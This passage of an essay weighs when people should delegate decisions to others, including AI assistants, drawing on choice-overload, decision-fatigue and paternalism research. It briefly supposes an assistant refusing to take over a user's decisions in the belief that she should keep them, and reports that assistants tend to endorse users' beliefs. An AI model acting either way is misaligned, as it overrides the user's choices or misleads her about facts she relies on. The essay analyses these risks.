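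The two analyses conflict less than the published exchange suggests. Chernev and colleagues can be right that overload appears under certain conditions, and Scheibehenne and colleagues can be right that those conditions held in only some of the experiments. They still disagree about whether anyone can predict which sets of options will cause overload. The four conditions are a reasonable start, but researchers found them by sorting existing results, which is easier than predicting new ones.

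Later reviews have not settled much. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* presents overload as an effect replicated with many products and populations, and describes an excessive number of options as mostly a disadvantage to buyers and sellers. It also mentions an ordinary grocery store with 285 types of cookies and 275 types of cereal. If large ranges generally discouraged people from buying, the managers of such a store ought to have noticed. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite other researchers' analyses of sales data that support this reasoning. Sales sometimes rose when retailers cut their range, but often they fell or stayed the same.

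The woman's insurance renewal meets all four conditions. The policies are complicated and hard to compare, she probably has no firm views about deductibles, and she wants to get it over with. If overload exists anywhere, it could plausibly affect her. But in one experiment in the 2010 analysis, Scheibehenne and Todd asked 191 people to choose from 6 or 63 mutual funds, and found no overload even though mutual funds are hardly simpler than insurance.

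### Whether making the choice easier helps

An assistant could make a decision easier without taking it over, by cutting the forty plans down to a few good ones. Online shops and streaming services already narrow choices this way. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this approach in *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*. They used no AI system, but their set-up resembles an AI recommender.

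Seo and colleagues had people rate film posters on an 11-point scale and later choose one from sets of 6, 12, 16 or 24. They measured how much lower the person had rated the chosen poster than their highest-rated poster in the set. They also tracked eye movements and recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes. In the first experiment, with 17 people, the easy sets contained only posters the person liked, as if a recommender had removed the rest, and the hard sets contained only posters the person disliked. In the second, 28 people bookmarked their favourites and then chose either from sets built around the bookmarks or from comparable sets without them.

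People chose faster with both kinds of help, taking 5.9 seconds instead of 7.4 in the first experiment and 5.5 instead of 6.3 in the second. Their choices did not improve. With liked posters, they fell further short of their own favourite as the set grew, and with bookmarks they did about as well as without. Eye tracking suggests this was because people looked at a smaller share of the options and went back to them less often. Seo and colleagues conclude that people could have used the effort they saved to compare the remaining options more carefully, but did not.

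The first experiment is less convincing than it looks because ratings in the disliked sets were closer together, with a spread of 0.41 points compared with 1.07 in the liked sets, so people had less to lose there by choosing carelessly. The measure used in both experiments also has a problem. A larger set usually contains a better best option, so a person can fall further short of the best while ending up with something just as good as before. This still counts as an error cost under Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's definition, which is based on losses from the best outcome, but someone who only wants a decent film might not care.

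Participants enjoyed the easier choices more and were more satisfied with them, but they also felt less confident and reported more regret. In the first experiment, average regret rose from 2.9 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale. This combination is odd, and Seo and colleagues warn against reading much into ratings given after the fact. But the 1998 essay counts expected regret as a decision cost, and making a choice quicker evidently doesn't have to reduce it.

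In the insurance trial by Bundorf and colleagues, people who got personalised advice saved money but spent longer choosing, whereas participants in Seo and colleagues' experiments saved time but chose no better. This could be because the insurance software told people what each plan would probably cost them, which they didn't know, while a shortlist of film posters adds no information about the films. With two such different tasks, that is only a guess. Neither kind of help gave people both a better choice and a quicker one, which is what a person hopes for from a delegate. But people still made the final choice themselves in both cases, so neither study shows how well a delegate would have done.

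### Judges, doctors and analysts

In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) define decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort. They expected tired family doctors in Australia to prescribe more of the drugs doctors already overprescribe, such as antibiotics and opioids, because writing a prescription is easier than explaining why the patient doesn't need one.

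The most famous evidence comes from a 2011 study of parole hearings in Israel. Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that prisoners were much more likely to get parole if their cases came up early in the day or just after a food break. They argued that the order of cases was effectively random, and that judges worn down by a run of hard cases fell back on the easy, safe option of keeping the prisoner in prison.

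The argument assumes that the order of cases was unrelated to their likely outcomes. If prisoners without lawyers tended to come up last before each break, or if judges put off cases that looked likely to take long as lunch approached, refusals would cluster before breaks even without fatigue. Critics have mostly argued that Danziger and colleagues overestimated the effect. Later research on judges has had mixed results, and one unpublished attempt to confirm the result found a weaker effect.

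Similar patterns appear in other jobs. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them on healthcare and 5 on financial analysis. The largest sample it lists is 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which analysts became less accurate and relied more on shortcuts as they issued more forecasts in a day. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* mentions research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shift went on and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. In a Swedish orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the patients they saw first in a half-day shift and about 20% of those they saw last.

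Tired doctors in these studies prescribe more and operate less, and tired judges refuse more. Each result has a sensible explanation, but researchers could probably have explained the opposite result as easily. If surgeons had booked more operations late in the day, they might have been avoiding long talks about alternatives. Unless researchers predict in advance how fatigue will affect decisions, they can attribute almost any trend over the course of a day to it.

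The theory behind decision fatigue also has weak support. It comes from the psychologist Roy Baumeister's idea that self-control uses up a limited resource, leaving people in a state called ego depletion. In two large projects, led by Martin Hagger in 2016 and Kathleen Vohs in 2021, many laboratories ran the same tests of ego depletion, and the average effect in each project was close to zero. Participants did a tiring task and then another that needed self-control, which is not quite the same as making a long series of decisions. Decision fatigue could also occur without a limited resource. Many psychologists now think mental effort becomes more burdensome the longer a person keeps going, so that a tired person could still think hard but is less willing to.

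### The Swedish nurses

In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) report one of the most careful tests so far. They studied nurses who answer a national medical advice line in Sweden. For each call, a nurse rates how urgently the patient needs to see someone, from 0 (wait) to 4 (immediately). Nurses take an average of about 21 calls, one after another, in a shift of six to eight hours, and the work is repetitive and difficult.

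The study was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before the researchers had the data. They developed the plan using 203,100 earlier judgements from the same service, then tested it on 231,076 new calls taken by 174 nurses. They predicted in the plan that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for each kind of complaint, and would give higher ratings overall, since sending a patient to a doctor is safer than asking more questions. Both predictions come from an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the effort of getting it, and fatigue makes thinking take more effort.

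Between one and five in the afternoon, nurses who started in the morning work alongside nurses who have just arrived, and the phone system assigns calls more or less at random. The morning nurses had been working for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and about 4 calls for the afternoon nurses. Random assignment removes the problem with the parole study, because nobody could have saved the difficult callers for the tired nurses. Andersson and colleagues also compared calls just before and just after a break in busy periods.

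In the overlap, the tired morning nurses' urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher than the fresh nurses' (95% interval about zero to 0.10), a difference of at most about 0.15 points on the 0-to-4 scale. Their odds of giving their usual rating were 1.07 times as high (interval 0.94 to 1.20). If fresh nurses gave their usual rating in 48% of calls, tired nurses would do so in 46% to 53%. Around breaks, both differences were slightly opposite to what decision fatigue predicts, with nurses giving their usual rating less often before a break than after it.

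Andersson and colleagues report evidence of more than 22 to 1 against fatigue in all four tests. These ratios are Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data, and they depend heavily on how the fatigue hypothesis is set up. The analysis plan allowed the effect of fatigue on urgency to vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, although the urgency scale only runs from 0 to 4. Most of the effects this allows are impossibly large, so the comparison would favour "no effect" almost regardless of what the nurses did. The published estimate for the overlap is 0.071 points, with a standard error of 0.038. A rough recalculation using the effect size they had planned to detect, 0.2 standard deviations, gives about 1.4 to 1 in favour of fatigue, which is practically no evidence either way.

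The intervals don't have this problem, so they are a better reason to accept the main conclusion. Even the top of the urgency interval is half the effect the study was looking for, and far smaller than the drop from 40% to 20% at the orthopaedic clinic. Emil Persson, who led the orthopaedic study, also co-wrote the new one, so he had no obvious reason to want this result.

Andersson and colleagues also show how easily they could have found decision fatigue. Nurses in their study gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. This rise looks like fatigue, but people who ring at midnight are probably sicker than people who ring at eight in the morning, and other clinics are closed. Many studies that support decision fatigue rely on this kind of comparison, which is a good reason to trust them less.

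The result has limits. The nurses are specialists who do this every day, and software guides them through the caller's symptoms, which might keep their judgements steady when they're tired. Andersson and colleagues wanted to examine how nurses used the software but lacked the data. They also didn't ask the nurses how tired they felt. They think the findings cast serious doubt on decision fatigue as a general effect, but allow that a weaker or more context-dependent effect may exist. The woman with the tax form has no such software and no training in tax. Her working day is also already over, whereas the study compared hours within a shift.

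### Whether the case for delegating needs either effect

The case for delegating depends on decision costs and error costs, which exist even without overload or fatigue. In the insurance example, the woman saves $255 by using a sound delegate, because the work would take her six hours and she isn't good at it. If tiredness raised her chance of choosing a wrong plan from 50% to 55%, her expected loss would go up by $20, which would hardly change her decision. That shift is about as large as would be consistent with the nurse data, which concern a different kind of judgement. Fatigue could matter more for the woman with practice, who gains only $35 from delegating. If it raised her chance of a mistake from 25% to 34%, that gain would double.

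The evidence that people make expensive mistakes also holds up without choice overload, since the costly choice that Liu and Sydnor studied was between only two kinds of plan. The experiments in the 2010 analysis measured whether people chose anything, how much they consumed and how satisfied they were, but not how long they took to choose. An average effect of zero on satisfaction is therefore compatible with a menu that takes someone a whole evening to choose from.

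Saving time and avoiding errors can justify delegating decisions that are long and technical and have a fairly clear right answer, such as insurance renewals and tax returns. They are much weaker reasons for delegating small or personal decisions. Saving a second and a half on choosing a film, for example, is not a reason to delegate the choice. The case for delegating those decisions has to rest on how choosing feels, including the boredom, the worry, and the wish not to be responsible. The nurse study doesn't count against this case. Andersson and colleagues say they dispute the supposed effects of fatigue on behaviour, not that people feel tired or suffer from it. Someone can make her twenty-sixth decision of the day as well as her first and still hate making it, and that counts as a burden of deciding.

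Even if overload were common, it would be a better argument for a shorter list of options than for delegating, because people can shorten the list without giving up the choice. The woman could decide to look at only five plans. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* describes an experiment in which people could do an exercise for their mental health. Those with 4 or 16 exercises to choose from were more satisfied with their decision than those who got only one, and appeared more likely to do an exercise at all. A person who delegates also ends up with one option that somebody else selected, but she may mind much less because, unlike the people in that experiment, she asked for it.

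### A request made while tired

Fatigue is often given as a reason to hand decisions over, because people who decide badly when they're tired should let someone else decide at those times. But handing decisions over is also a decision, and people may be tired when they make it. If a woman asks an AI assistant to run her finances after a day's work, when she is too tired to choose an insurance plan, there is some reason to think she is also too tired to decide who should choose her plans for the next ten years.

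If decision fatigue is as strong as the parole study suggested, it is a strong reason to delegate and an equally strong reason to doubt a tired person's request to delegate. If it is as weak as the nurse study suggests, it adds little to the case for delegating and gives little reason to dismiss the request. The request might still be a poor guide to what the person would want on reflection, but mainly for reasons other than fatigue, such as not knowing what the assistant can do.

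The two sides don't always balance, because a handover affects more than the decisions it replaces. Choosing the wrong plan on a bad evening costs her $400 this year. Handing everything to an assistant that the seller steers could cost her about $200 every year until she notices, and she would also lose practice at deciding. If fatigue matters at all, it matters more for the broad request, though less if the request is easy to undo and she reviews it when she's rested.

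It isn't clear which way tiredness would push her. In the parole study and in the predictions for the nurses, tired people fall back on what they usually do. For the woman, that would mean renewing last year's policy and leaving the assistant as it is, since she doesn't feel like taking an hour and a half to set up a delegate properly. But if she can hand over everything with one sentence, that becomes the easiest option, and fatigue should make her more likely to choose it. So the risk depends partly on the product. The less effort it takes to give an assistant sweeping powers, the weaker a tired person's request is as evidence of what she would want on Saturday.

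Leaving both renewals until the weekend would also deal with her tiredness, if the deadlines allow it. This works for a few large decisions, but not for the small ones that come up every evening, because they would fill the weekend. Some people are also no less tired on Saturday.

Fatigue justifies delegation best when the person asks for it in advance. On a free morning, the woman might think about what her evenings are like and tell the assistant to deal with the bank's messages after eight. She would know how tired she gets, but she wouldn't be too tired to understand what she was asking for. Even if decision fatigue is weak, she might want this because she'd like her evenings back. Her request at nine o'clock could well reflect the same wish, even though she was tired when she made it.

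## Sunstein's case for respecting a choice not to choose

Even if the woman's request at nine o'clock is a fair guide to what she wants for her evenings, someone who believes she ought to run her own finances could build an assistant that keeps handing decisions back to her. Sunstein argued against this in *Choosing Not to Choose*, a 2014 article in the *Duke Law Journal*, and at more length in a 2015 book of the same name. He claimed that making people choose when they would rather not can be as paternalistic as choosing for them, though he mostly had governments, employers and shops in mind.

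### Failing to choose and choosing not to

An employee who never returns her pension form goes into her employer's default plan. She may have lost the form, or she may have left it blank because she thought the people who designed the default knew more about pensions than she did. She has chosen not to choose only if she left it blank on purpose.

Sunstein also counts people who would choose not to choose if someone asked them. That is reasonable, since most people are never asked, but it makes his view harder to test. An employer's records don't distinguish employees who lost the form from those who left it blank on purpose, so if nine in ten stay in the standard plan, we learn little about how many wanted somebody else to decide. We learn more when people go to some trouble to hand a decision over. Sunstein thinks many would pay a considerable amount for an institution they trust to choose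 their health or retirement plan. The woman's request is some evidence that she wanted to hand over her decision, though typing one sentence isn't much trouble.

People may choose not to choose because they know too little about the subject, have no time, dislike being responsible, or expect to regret a bad choice more if it was their own. Some also know their own biases. A woman who is always too optimistic about her health may suspect that she would buy too little insurance, and may prefer to leave the choice to someone who doesn't share her optimism. She has to reflect on her own thinking to see this. Delegating helps her only if she is right about her bias and the delegate doesn't have a worse one.

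Sunstein attributes part of the wish not to choose to limited "bandwidth", meaning the attention a person has available. Even someone who isn't tired has only so much of it, and if she spends an hour on a pension, she has an hour less for everything else.

### Dworkin on whether more choice is better

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had already questioned the value of extra choices in *Is more choice better than less?*, an essay from 1982 that became a chapter of his book on autonomy. Some course notes on the essay, Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, set out the assumption he attacked, which is the one that made the jam and chocolate results surprising: extra options can't hurt. In mathematical terms, if everything on a short menu S is also on a longer menu T, then

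best value on T ≥ best value on S.

This is true, but it applies to a real person only if reading the longer menu takes her no time or effort and each item is worth the same to her on either menu. Reading does take time and effort, as when someone compares insurance policies. Dworkin also argued that a new option can change what the old ones are worth.

One of his cases is the decision to have a child with a congenital condition such as Down's syndrome. Before prenatal tests and legal abortion, parents had little say in this. Now it is more of a choice, so others can hold them responsible for it. Parents who would never have ended the pregnancy have the same child they would have had anyway, but they may now have to justify themselves to relatives, insurers or strangers. Declining the test doesn't avoid this, because that is also a choice they may have to justify.

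This case supports delegation less than it might seem to. If the parents ask their doctor to decide, the option still exists, and they have chosen who will use it. Other people can blame them for that choice too. Delegating relieves them of responsibility only so far as they and others accept that it has passed to the doctor. Dworkin's argument also applies when a good delegate becomes available. Once a reliable tax assistant exists, someone who does her own taxes and makes an expensive mistake may have to explain why she didn't use it.

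*Do we have too much choice?* lists Dworkin among several philosophers who hold, or seem to assume, what it calls the Sufficiency View. On this view, expanding people's freedom of choice is an important goal only up to some level, not far from what well-off people in rich liberal countries have now. More choice beyond that level adds nothing to their wellbeing or autonomy, according to the view. Sunstein's case doesn't depend on this, because a person can be glad to have forty insurance plans available and still want someone else to choose one. A good delegate might even make having many options more valuable, since the person wouldn't have to read through them all.

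### Choice-requiring paternalism

Sunstein argues that requiring people to choose can itself be paternalistic, though many people who dislike paternalism favor active choosing because it seems to avoid steering anyone. In his examples, Jones thinks he is unlikely to choose a good retirement plan and would prefer to rely on a specialist, and Smith is very busy and would rather focus on things that matter more to her than health insurance. If their employer makes them choose anyway because it thinks choosing will be good for them, it overrides their choice about who decides. Sunstein calls this choice-requiring paternalism.

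The motive for requiring a choice matters. An employer that makes Jones choose because it doesn't know which plan suits him isn't being paternalistic, and neither is a state that makes drivers say whether they will donate their organs, if it does so for the sake of patients. Jones could be equally annoyed in all three situations and unable to tell them apart. A company that says it wants to empower its customers may mainly want them to take the blame if something goes wrong.

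Sunstein thinks choice-requiring paternalism is sometimes acceptable. He and the economist Richard Thaler had earlier defended "libertarian paternalism", which means steering people while leaving them free to do something else. Active choosing is a form of this if people can opt out and take a default (the option they get if they do nothing), and Sunstein often finds this version attractive. If they can't opt out, it is ordinary, nonlibertarian paternalism. Either way, an institution that insists on active choosing has to show that the benefits to people outweigh the burdens, and can't claim merely to be staying out of their lives.

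An assistant could be doing the same thing if it refused to take over the woman's large decisions because it was sure she would want to keep them. The refusal would be a mild nudge if she could overrule it by repeating her request. Otherwise, the assistant would be treating its own view of how she should live as hers.

Making Jones choose still seems a much smaller intrusion than choosing for him. He loses an evening but keeps control of his pension. He can also ask his sister which plan she has and copy it onto the form, which effectively delegates the choice to her. Choice-requiring paternalism therefore seems to do modest harm in most cases. It does more harm to people who have nobody to copy from, and they are often the ones who most need a specialist.

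### Mill's argument and the argument from autonomy

The best-known argument against paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that people know their own circumstances and feelings far better than officials, who have to work from general assumptions that may not fit the case. So if the aim is for people's lives to go well, officials should generally let them decide. Sunstein applies this argument to the choice of whether to decide for oneself. Smith knows what else she has to do this week, and Jones knows his record with money. An employer that insists on active choosing relies on a general assumption that choosing is good for people, which may be wrong for both of them.

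Mill's argument carries over only in part, though. Smith is the best judge of how much she dislikes paperwork and what her time is worth, but whether she should delegate also depends on the delegate, and she may know very little about it. The woman with the insurance renewal, for example, may not know whether the seller steers her assistant. So Mill's argument gives an employer or a regulator a reason to respect her decision about her own time, and to tell her what they know about the delegate. It gives them much less reason to trust her judgement of a delegate that others have been able to inspect and she hasn't.

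Other people oppose paternalism even when it would make someone better off, because they think adults are entitled to run their own lives. Sunstein answers that choosing who will decide is part of running one's life, so refusing a person's delegation also fails to respect her autonomy. He adds that delegation can make people freer. For example, when companies can predict what a household will buy, letting them send it automatically might simplify life and leave people more time for what they care about.

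Whether this is convincing depends on what autonomy means. If it is a right to decide, a person who hands over a decision is exercising that right, much as someone who gives money away is exercising her ownership of it. If it is a way of living in which people make up their own minds, someone who delegates a great deal has less of it, however freely she chose to delegate. Mill's book also contains support for this second view. He compared people's mental and moral powers to muscles, which grow only with use, and he had a low opinion of anyone who let the world choose his plan of life for him.

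Dworkin's position fits Sunstein's better. He thought being recognised as someone capable of making choices has value in itself, and that this doesn't require having as many choices as possible. On that view, the woman loses nothing important when somebody else chooses her insurance plan, but an assistant that refuses to believe she means it fails to recognise her as capable of choosing. This argument works for one decision or ten. Whether it works for someone who has handed over nearly everything is less clear, since at some point there is little left for anyone to recognise. Mill himself opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery, though that is a far more extreme case than letting someone else renew their insurance.

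### Asking people whether they want to choose

An institution that doesn't know whether people want to choose could ask them. Sunstein calls this simplified active choosing. Instead of making new employees select a health plan, the employer asks whether they want to select one or take the standard plan. This lets employees choose without forcing anyone to study the plans. Ticked boxes also give the employer a better record of employees' decisions than unreturned forms would.

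Sunstein recognises that the question is itself a burden. To answer it sensibly, an employee needs some idea of how good the standard plan is and how much work it would take to find a better one, and learning this is a fair part of the work she hoped to avoid. Some people would choose not to be asked at all. The employer could first ask them whether they want the question, but that is another question, and at some point someone has to assume what the person wants. Dworkin's point about responsibility also applies. An employee who ticks "choose for me" and gets a bad plan may blame herself, which she couldn't do if she had never seen the question.

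Roughly, a question is worth asking when its expected benefit exceeds the cost of the woman's time. At the $30 an hour from the insurance example (the other figures are again invented), a one-minute question costs her 50 cents. Twenty of them every evening would cost $3,650 a year, far more than she stands to lose by choosing the wrong insurance plan. The expected benefit is the chance that she would give an unexpected answer, multiplied by how much that answer would be worth to her. If there is a one-in-fifty chance that she would want to dispute a $2 bank charge, asking is worth 4 cents. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that she would spot something worth $400 in her insurance renewal, asking is worth $20. On these figures, a good assistant would ask about the renewal but not the charge.

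This only works if the assistant can estimate those chances, and the calculation counts the minute but not the irritation. It also treats each question separately. The twentieth question of an evening probably bothers her more than the first, so there is reason to save up the small ones and ask them together.

### What people lose by not choosing

Sunstein takes seriously the concern that people who don't choose miss the chance to develop their own preferences and values, as well as practice at choosing. Someone who has only heard music that other people picked may never find out what she likes.

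Losing skill may matter less than it seems for the decisions people most want to give up. People learn from a choice only if they find out how it turned out. The woman may discover that her plan doesn't cover a crown on her tooth, but not what the other thirty-nine plans would have cost her over the year. With so little feedback, the improvement assumed in the insurance example might take much longer than a few years, or never happen. By contrast, she knows within a few minutes whether she likes a song, but choosing music is quick and often pleasant, so she has little reason to delegate it.

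Budgeting may be an exception because, although it is tedious, it makes people decide what matters to them. Dayton Daily News' *Thoughts on predictive shopping?* quotes the Forbes writer Evan Selinger making a similar point about grocery lists, which he defends because writing one makes people think beyond the present. That may overstate the value of a grocery list, but the idea is more plausible for a household's finances. A couple who argue about whether to pay for a holiday or a new boiler learn something about each other that they wouldn't learn if their account were managed well for them.

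Doerfler, in *Affording Choice*, a review of the 2015 book, thinks Sunstein concedes too much here. Sunstein worries that a default based on people's past choices would keep giving them more of the same. Doerfler replies that a designer could build in variety, such as by making 2% of someone's films contemporary Scandinavian ones. He adds that people who choose for themselves aren't necessarily adventurous. Faced with thousands of films, they apply a few crude filters and end up with, for example, another Bond film. He admits that he could choose Scandinavian films himself but doesn't, so he might do better to rely on Netflix.

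This is a good reply to the claim that delegation narrows people's tastes, but a weaker one to the worry that it keeps people from forming their own preferences, because someone has to set the 2%. If Doerfler sets it, he has made a second-order decision about what sort of viewer he wants to be, and there is nothing wrong with that. If Netflix sets it, the company is shaping his taste, and he may later mistake the result for his own discovery. Either way, he learns what he thinks of the films he is shown, but not how to look for films himself.

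### Chooser's interests and people's differences

The case for delegating also gets weaker when whoever chooses is mistaken or self-interested. Doerfler's example is a car dealership that adds expensive and unnecessary features unless customers remove them. Sunstein argues that other dealers can win customers by offering better defaults, and that people reject a default if it is bad enough. Neither protects customers much from a default that is only slightly bad. Customers can't easily compare features they never thought about, and few will spend an hour getting rid of a $60 charge. The dealer therefore has a reason to keep each unnecessary feature just cheap enough that nobody objects, and together these charges could add up to a lot of money.

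People also tend strongly to stick with defaults. Rejecting one takes effort, people tend to assume that someone sensible set it for a good reason, and they feel more responsible for things they did than for things they let happen. Doerfler gives the example of a driver stuck in traffic, who feels worse if she overruled the satnav than if she followed it. Sticking with defaults saves people effort when the default is good, but it also makes a bad default harmful. A driver who follows her satnav only after working out the route herself gets no help from it.

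People also differ, and their tastes change. Almost everyone wants the fastest route, so one rule suits nearly all drivers, but hardly anyone would be happy with a standard wardrobe. Doerfler places health insurance and retirement savings somewhere between the two. Sunstein (2014), in *Active Choosing or Default Rules?*, advises policymakers that a default is better when the subject is complex and unfamiliar, so that people would find choosing hard and might seriously harm themselves by getting it wrong. Active choosing is better when people understand the subject, their situations vary, and the policymaker doesn't know enough to set good defaults.

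Health insurance falls between these recommendations because it is complicated and people's needs vary a lot. One solution is a personalised default, which uses what is known about a person and others like her to choose something that probably suits her. Such a default might account well for differences between people but adapt poorly when a person's circumstances change. A plan that suited a woman at 35, when she was healthy and had no children, could be wrong for her a few years later, and her past choices would be a poor guide to what she needs now. The case for delegating to someone who knows her is stronger if they check from time to time whether what they know is still true.

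### When choosing not to choose is itself a mistake

If people make predictable mistakes about insurance, they can also make them about whether to choose their own insurance. Sunstein gives two ways this can happen. After a recent bad experience, a person may give up on a whole class of decisions. For example, a man who lost money on one share might hand all his savings to an adviser, although the loss was bad luck and the adviser is no better an investor than he is. People may also focus too much on how unpleasant choosing is now and too little on the later drawbacks of not choosing.

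Economists often model this short-term thinking, which they call present bias, by multiplying all future costs by a number below one. Suppose the woman counts a future dollar as 50 cents. Choosing for herself would cost her $180 worth of time today and an expected $200 later from a wrong plan. An adviser would take none of her time, choose no better than she would, and charge her $300 at the end of the year.

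| | Cost now | Cost later | Total on reflection | How it feels tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses | $180 | $200 | $380 | $180 + half of $200 = $280 |
| The adviser chooses | $0 | $500 | $500 | half of $500 = $250 |

She would hire the adviser tonight, and would be wrong by her own standards, since it costs her $120 more over the year. Fatigue doesn't cause this mistake, and a well-rested person can make it too, so waiting until she is less tired wouldn't necessarily help. It would help to compare the two costs when both are about equally far in the future, for instance by deciding in March how to handle a renewal in November.

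Present bias can also stop people from delegating when they should. Setting up a good delegate takes effort now and pays off later, so a person who gives too much weight to the present may never get round to it. The bias is therefore no general reason to distrust people who choose not to choose, though it is a reason to be suspicious of delegates who are easy to hire but expensive to keep.

Sunstein's main argument still counts against using these biases to justify making everyone choose, because whoever does so has to know that a particular person's choice is biased, and institutions have biases and interests of their own. But the argument for respecting a delegation depends on how the person came to make it. If the man with the bad share learned that his loss was bad luck and still wanted the adviser, the objection from bias would be much weaker. Telling him this is also much less intrusive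 than refusing to let him hire an adviser.

### Surveys on buying things automatically

Sunstein also tested how many people would want someone else to choose for them. He used what he calls predictive shopping, in which a seller predicts what people will buy and sends it before they choose it. He asked people to imagine that an algorithm could predict their purchases with more than 99% accuracy, and that they could return anything they didn't want. In one version, they could enrol in a programme in which their favourite online bookseller sent them books and charged their credit card. In another, he asked whether they would approve if the bookseller enrolled them without their explicit consent. He asked similar questions about a home monitor that buys soap and toilet paper when they run out.

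His nationally representative sample had just under 500 Americans, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

| | Would sign up | Would approve of it without explicit consent |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 41% | 29% |
| Household goods | 38% | 31% |

The figures for household goods come from Sunstein's account in the *New York Times*. The law journal article reports that 32% would enrol and 38% approved of automatic buying, but says that explicit consent raised support. The *Times* figures fit that claim, so the article's two figures are probably swapped. The *Dayton Daily News*, reporting on Sunstein's *Times* piece at the time, also put support without consent at nearly 30%.

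Consent clearly matters to people, though the survey doesn't measure its effect cleanly. Being willing to sign up for something is different from approving of it as a practice. Someone might not want such a programme herself but not mind a company trying it, as long as she can leave.

Most people refused even when the algorithm was almost always right, which is more surprising. At 99% accuracy, a customer would have to send back about one book in a hundred. The programme would also save her the effort of shopping, so by the rule of minimising decision and error costs she should sign up unless something else matters to her. Perhaps she enjoys shopping, worries about her privacy, or doesn't believe the 99%. Sunstein mentions distrust of whoever runs the programme, and this fits the answers better than his suggestion that people may want to choose for themselves where shopping is fun, as it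 is with books. Hardly anyone shops for toilet paper for fun, yet the national sample was no keener on having it sent automatically than on having books sent.

An algorithm that perfectly predicts what someone will buy may still choose things she won't be glad to have bought. A bookseller using one would send her the kind of novel she always buys at the airport and never finishes. The algorithm follows her habits, so it gives her what she would want on reflection only when her habits match it, as they usually do for soap.

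Sunstein also put the questions to some university students in a smaller, more informal survey. Most rejected automatic book-buying, but 69% approved of the home monitor for household goods, even without their consent. People he recruited online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk were far less receptive. He thought the difference might arise because young people are more comfortable with technology that shops for them, or because Harvard undergraduates are unusually reluctant to spend time looking for household goods.

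Doerfler's simpler explanation is that Harvard undergraduates have more money. He cites a Federal Reserve study in which 47% of Americans said they couldn't cover an emergency expense of $400, or would have to borrow or sell something to do so. For many of them, the timing of a $20 purchase matters, because they may need to put off buying toilet paper until payday, and a monitor that buys it the moment it runs out could cause an overdraft. Sunstein's surveys don't show which explanation is right, because the students were younger and probably richer than the other groups. Asking people about their income would have helped separate the two explanations.

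If Doerfler is right, the people who would gain the most from delegating are often the least able to do so safely. Sunstein observes that poverty takes up much of people's attention, and he expects people on low incomes to benefit especially from good defaults. But someone who has to decide each month which bill can wait can't safely put them all on automatic payment. Doerfler concludes that personalised defaults might widen the gap between how much poor and rich people have to think about. He doesn't treat this as a decisive objection, since the same is true of most conveniences that richer people get first. But it does affect how to interpret a refusal, since a person may turn down automatic payment because she cares a great deal about making her own decisions, or only because she is temporarily short of money.

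## Whether an AI is a suitable delegate

A person may also turn down a delegate because she doubts it is any good. Sunstein's survey ruled out this doubt by describing a near-perfect algorithm, but the woman with the insurance renewals has to judge the assistant she actually has. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit mostly had spouses, friends and government agencies in mind. In their essay and Sunstein's later work, a good delegate knows the subject, doesn't share the delegator's biases and has no conflicting interests. The arrangement should also be fair to the delegate, and the delegator should be able to overrule or dismiss them. An AI differs from a spouse on each of these conditions.

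### Expertise and bias

An assistant that can read forty insurance policies in a minute probably knows enough to handle the renewal. But when the other side bargains, the result depends on how the assistant's skill compares with theirs. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which AI agents negotiated purchases with one another. Consumers whose agents ran on weaker models could systematically lose money. The woman's assistant might know far more about insurance than she does and still be outnegotiated by the insurer's.

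A delegate who shared her optimism about her health would buy her too little cover. An AI has no health of its own to be optimistic about, which helps, but much of what it knows about hers comes from her, and it may be too ready to agree. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. When Claude risked giving people a false picture of the world, it most often did so by endorsing what they already believed, and rarely by making things up. If the woman tells her assistant that she never gets ill, it may believe her and buy too little insurance. Giving it her medical bills would be safer than relying on her own description.

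An AI's errors also differ from a spouse's because many people use the same system. Suppose a million households delegate their renewals to one assistant, and each has the 20% chance of losing $400 from the earlier example. Their expected total loss is $80 million. If the errors are independent, as they roughly would be if every household had asked a different cousin, the total will almost certainly be within a million dollars of that. If the same flaw causes all the errors, there is an 80% chance that nobody loses anything and a 20% chance that the households lose $400 million. Real systems would fall somewhere in between.

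The woman's odds are the same in both cases, so her calculation gives her no reason to mind. But an insurer that found the assistant's blind spot could design a plan to exploit it, which would worsen her odds. Such a plan would be pointless against a million cousins. On the other hand, the assistant's maker can correct a blind spot for everybody once someone notices it.

### Fairness to the delegate

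The objection that delegation can be unfair to the delegate mostly doesn't apply to AI, because software has no free time to lose. Whether AI systems have interests that people can harm is an open question, which Sharma and colleagues raise in passing when discussing users who required Claude to call them "Master".

Software also makes delegating easier, both beforehand and at the moment of choice. The woman doesn't have to find a willing relative, explain herself, or return the favor. People who have nobody knowledgeable to ask gain the most.

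The burden of answering limits how often people can ask each other for advice, which does some good. A sister who gets her tenth question of the week may say that this one isn't hers to answer. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of users who consulted Claude in conversations of 40 to more than 300 exchanges about medical, legal and family matters, and even about whether to shower or eat first. Few people would ask a relative that often, or get answers if they did. When asking burdens no one, a person no longer has to consider which decisions are worth handing over, and may hand over small ones without thinking about it.

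### The maker's interests

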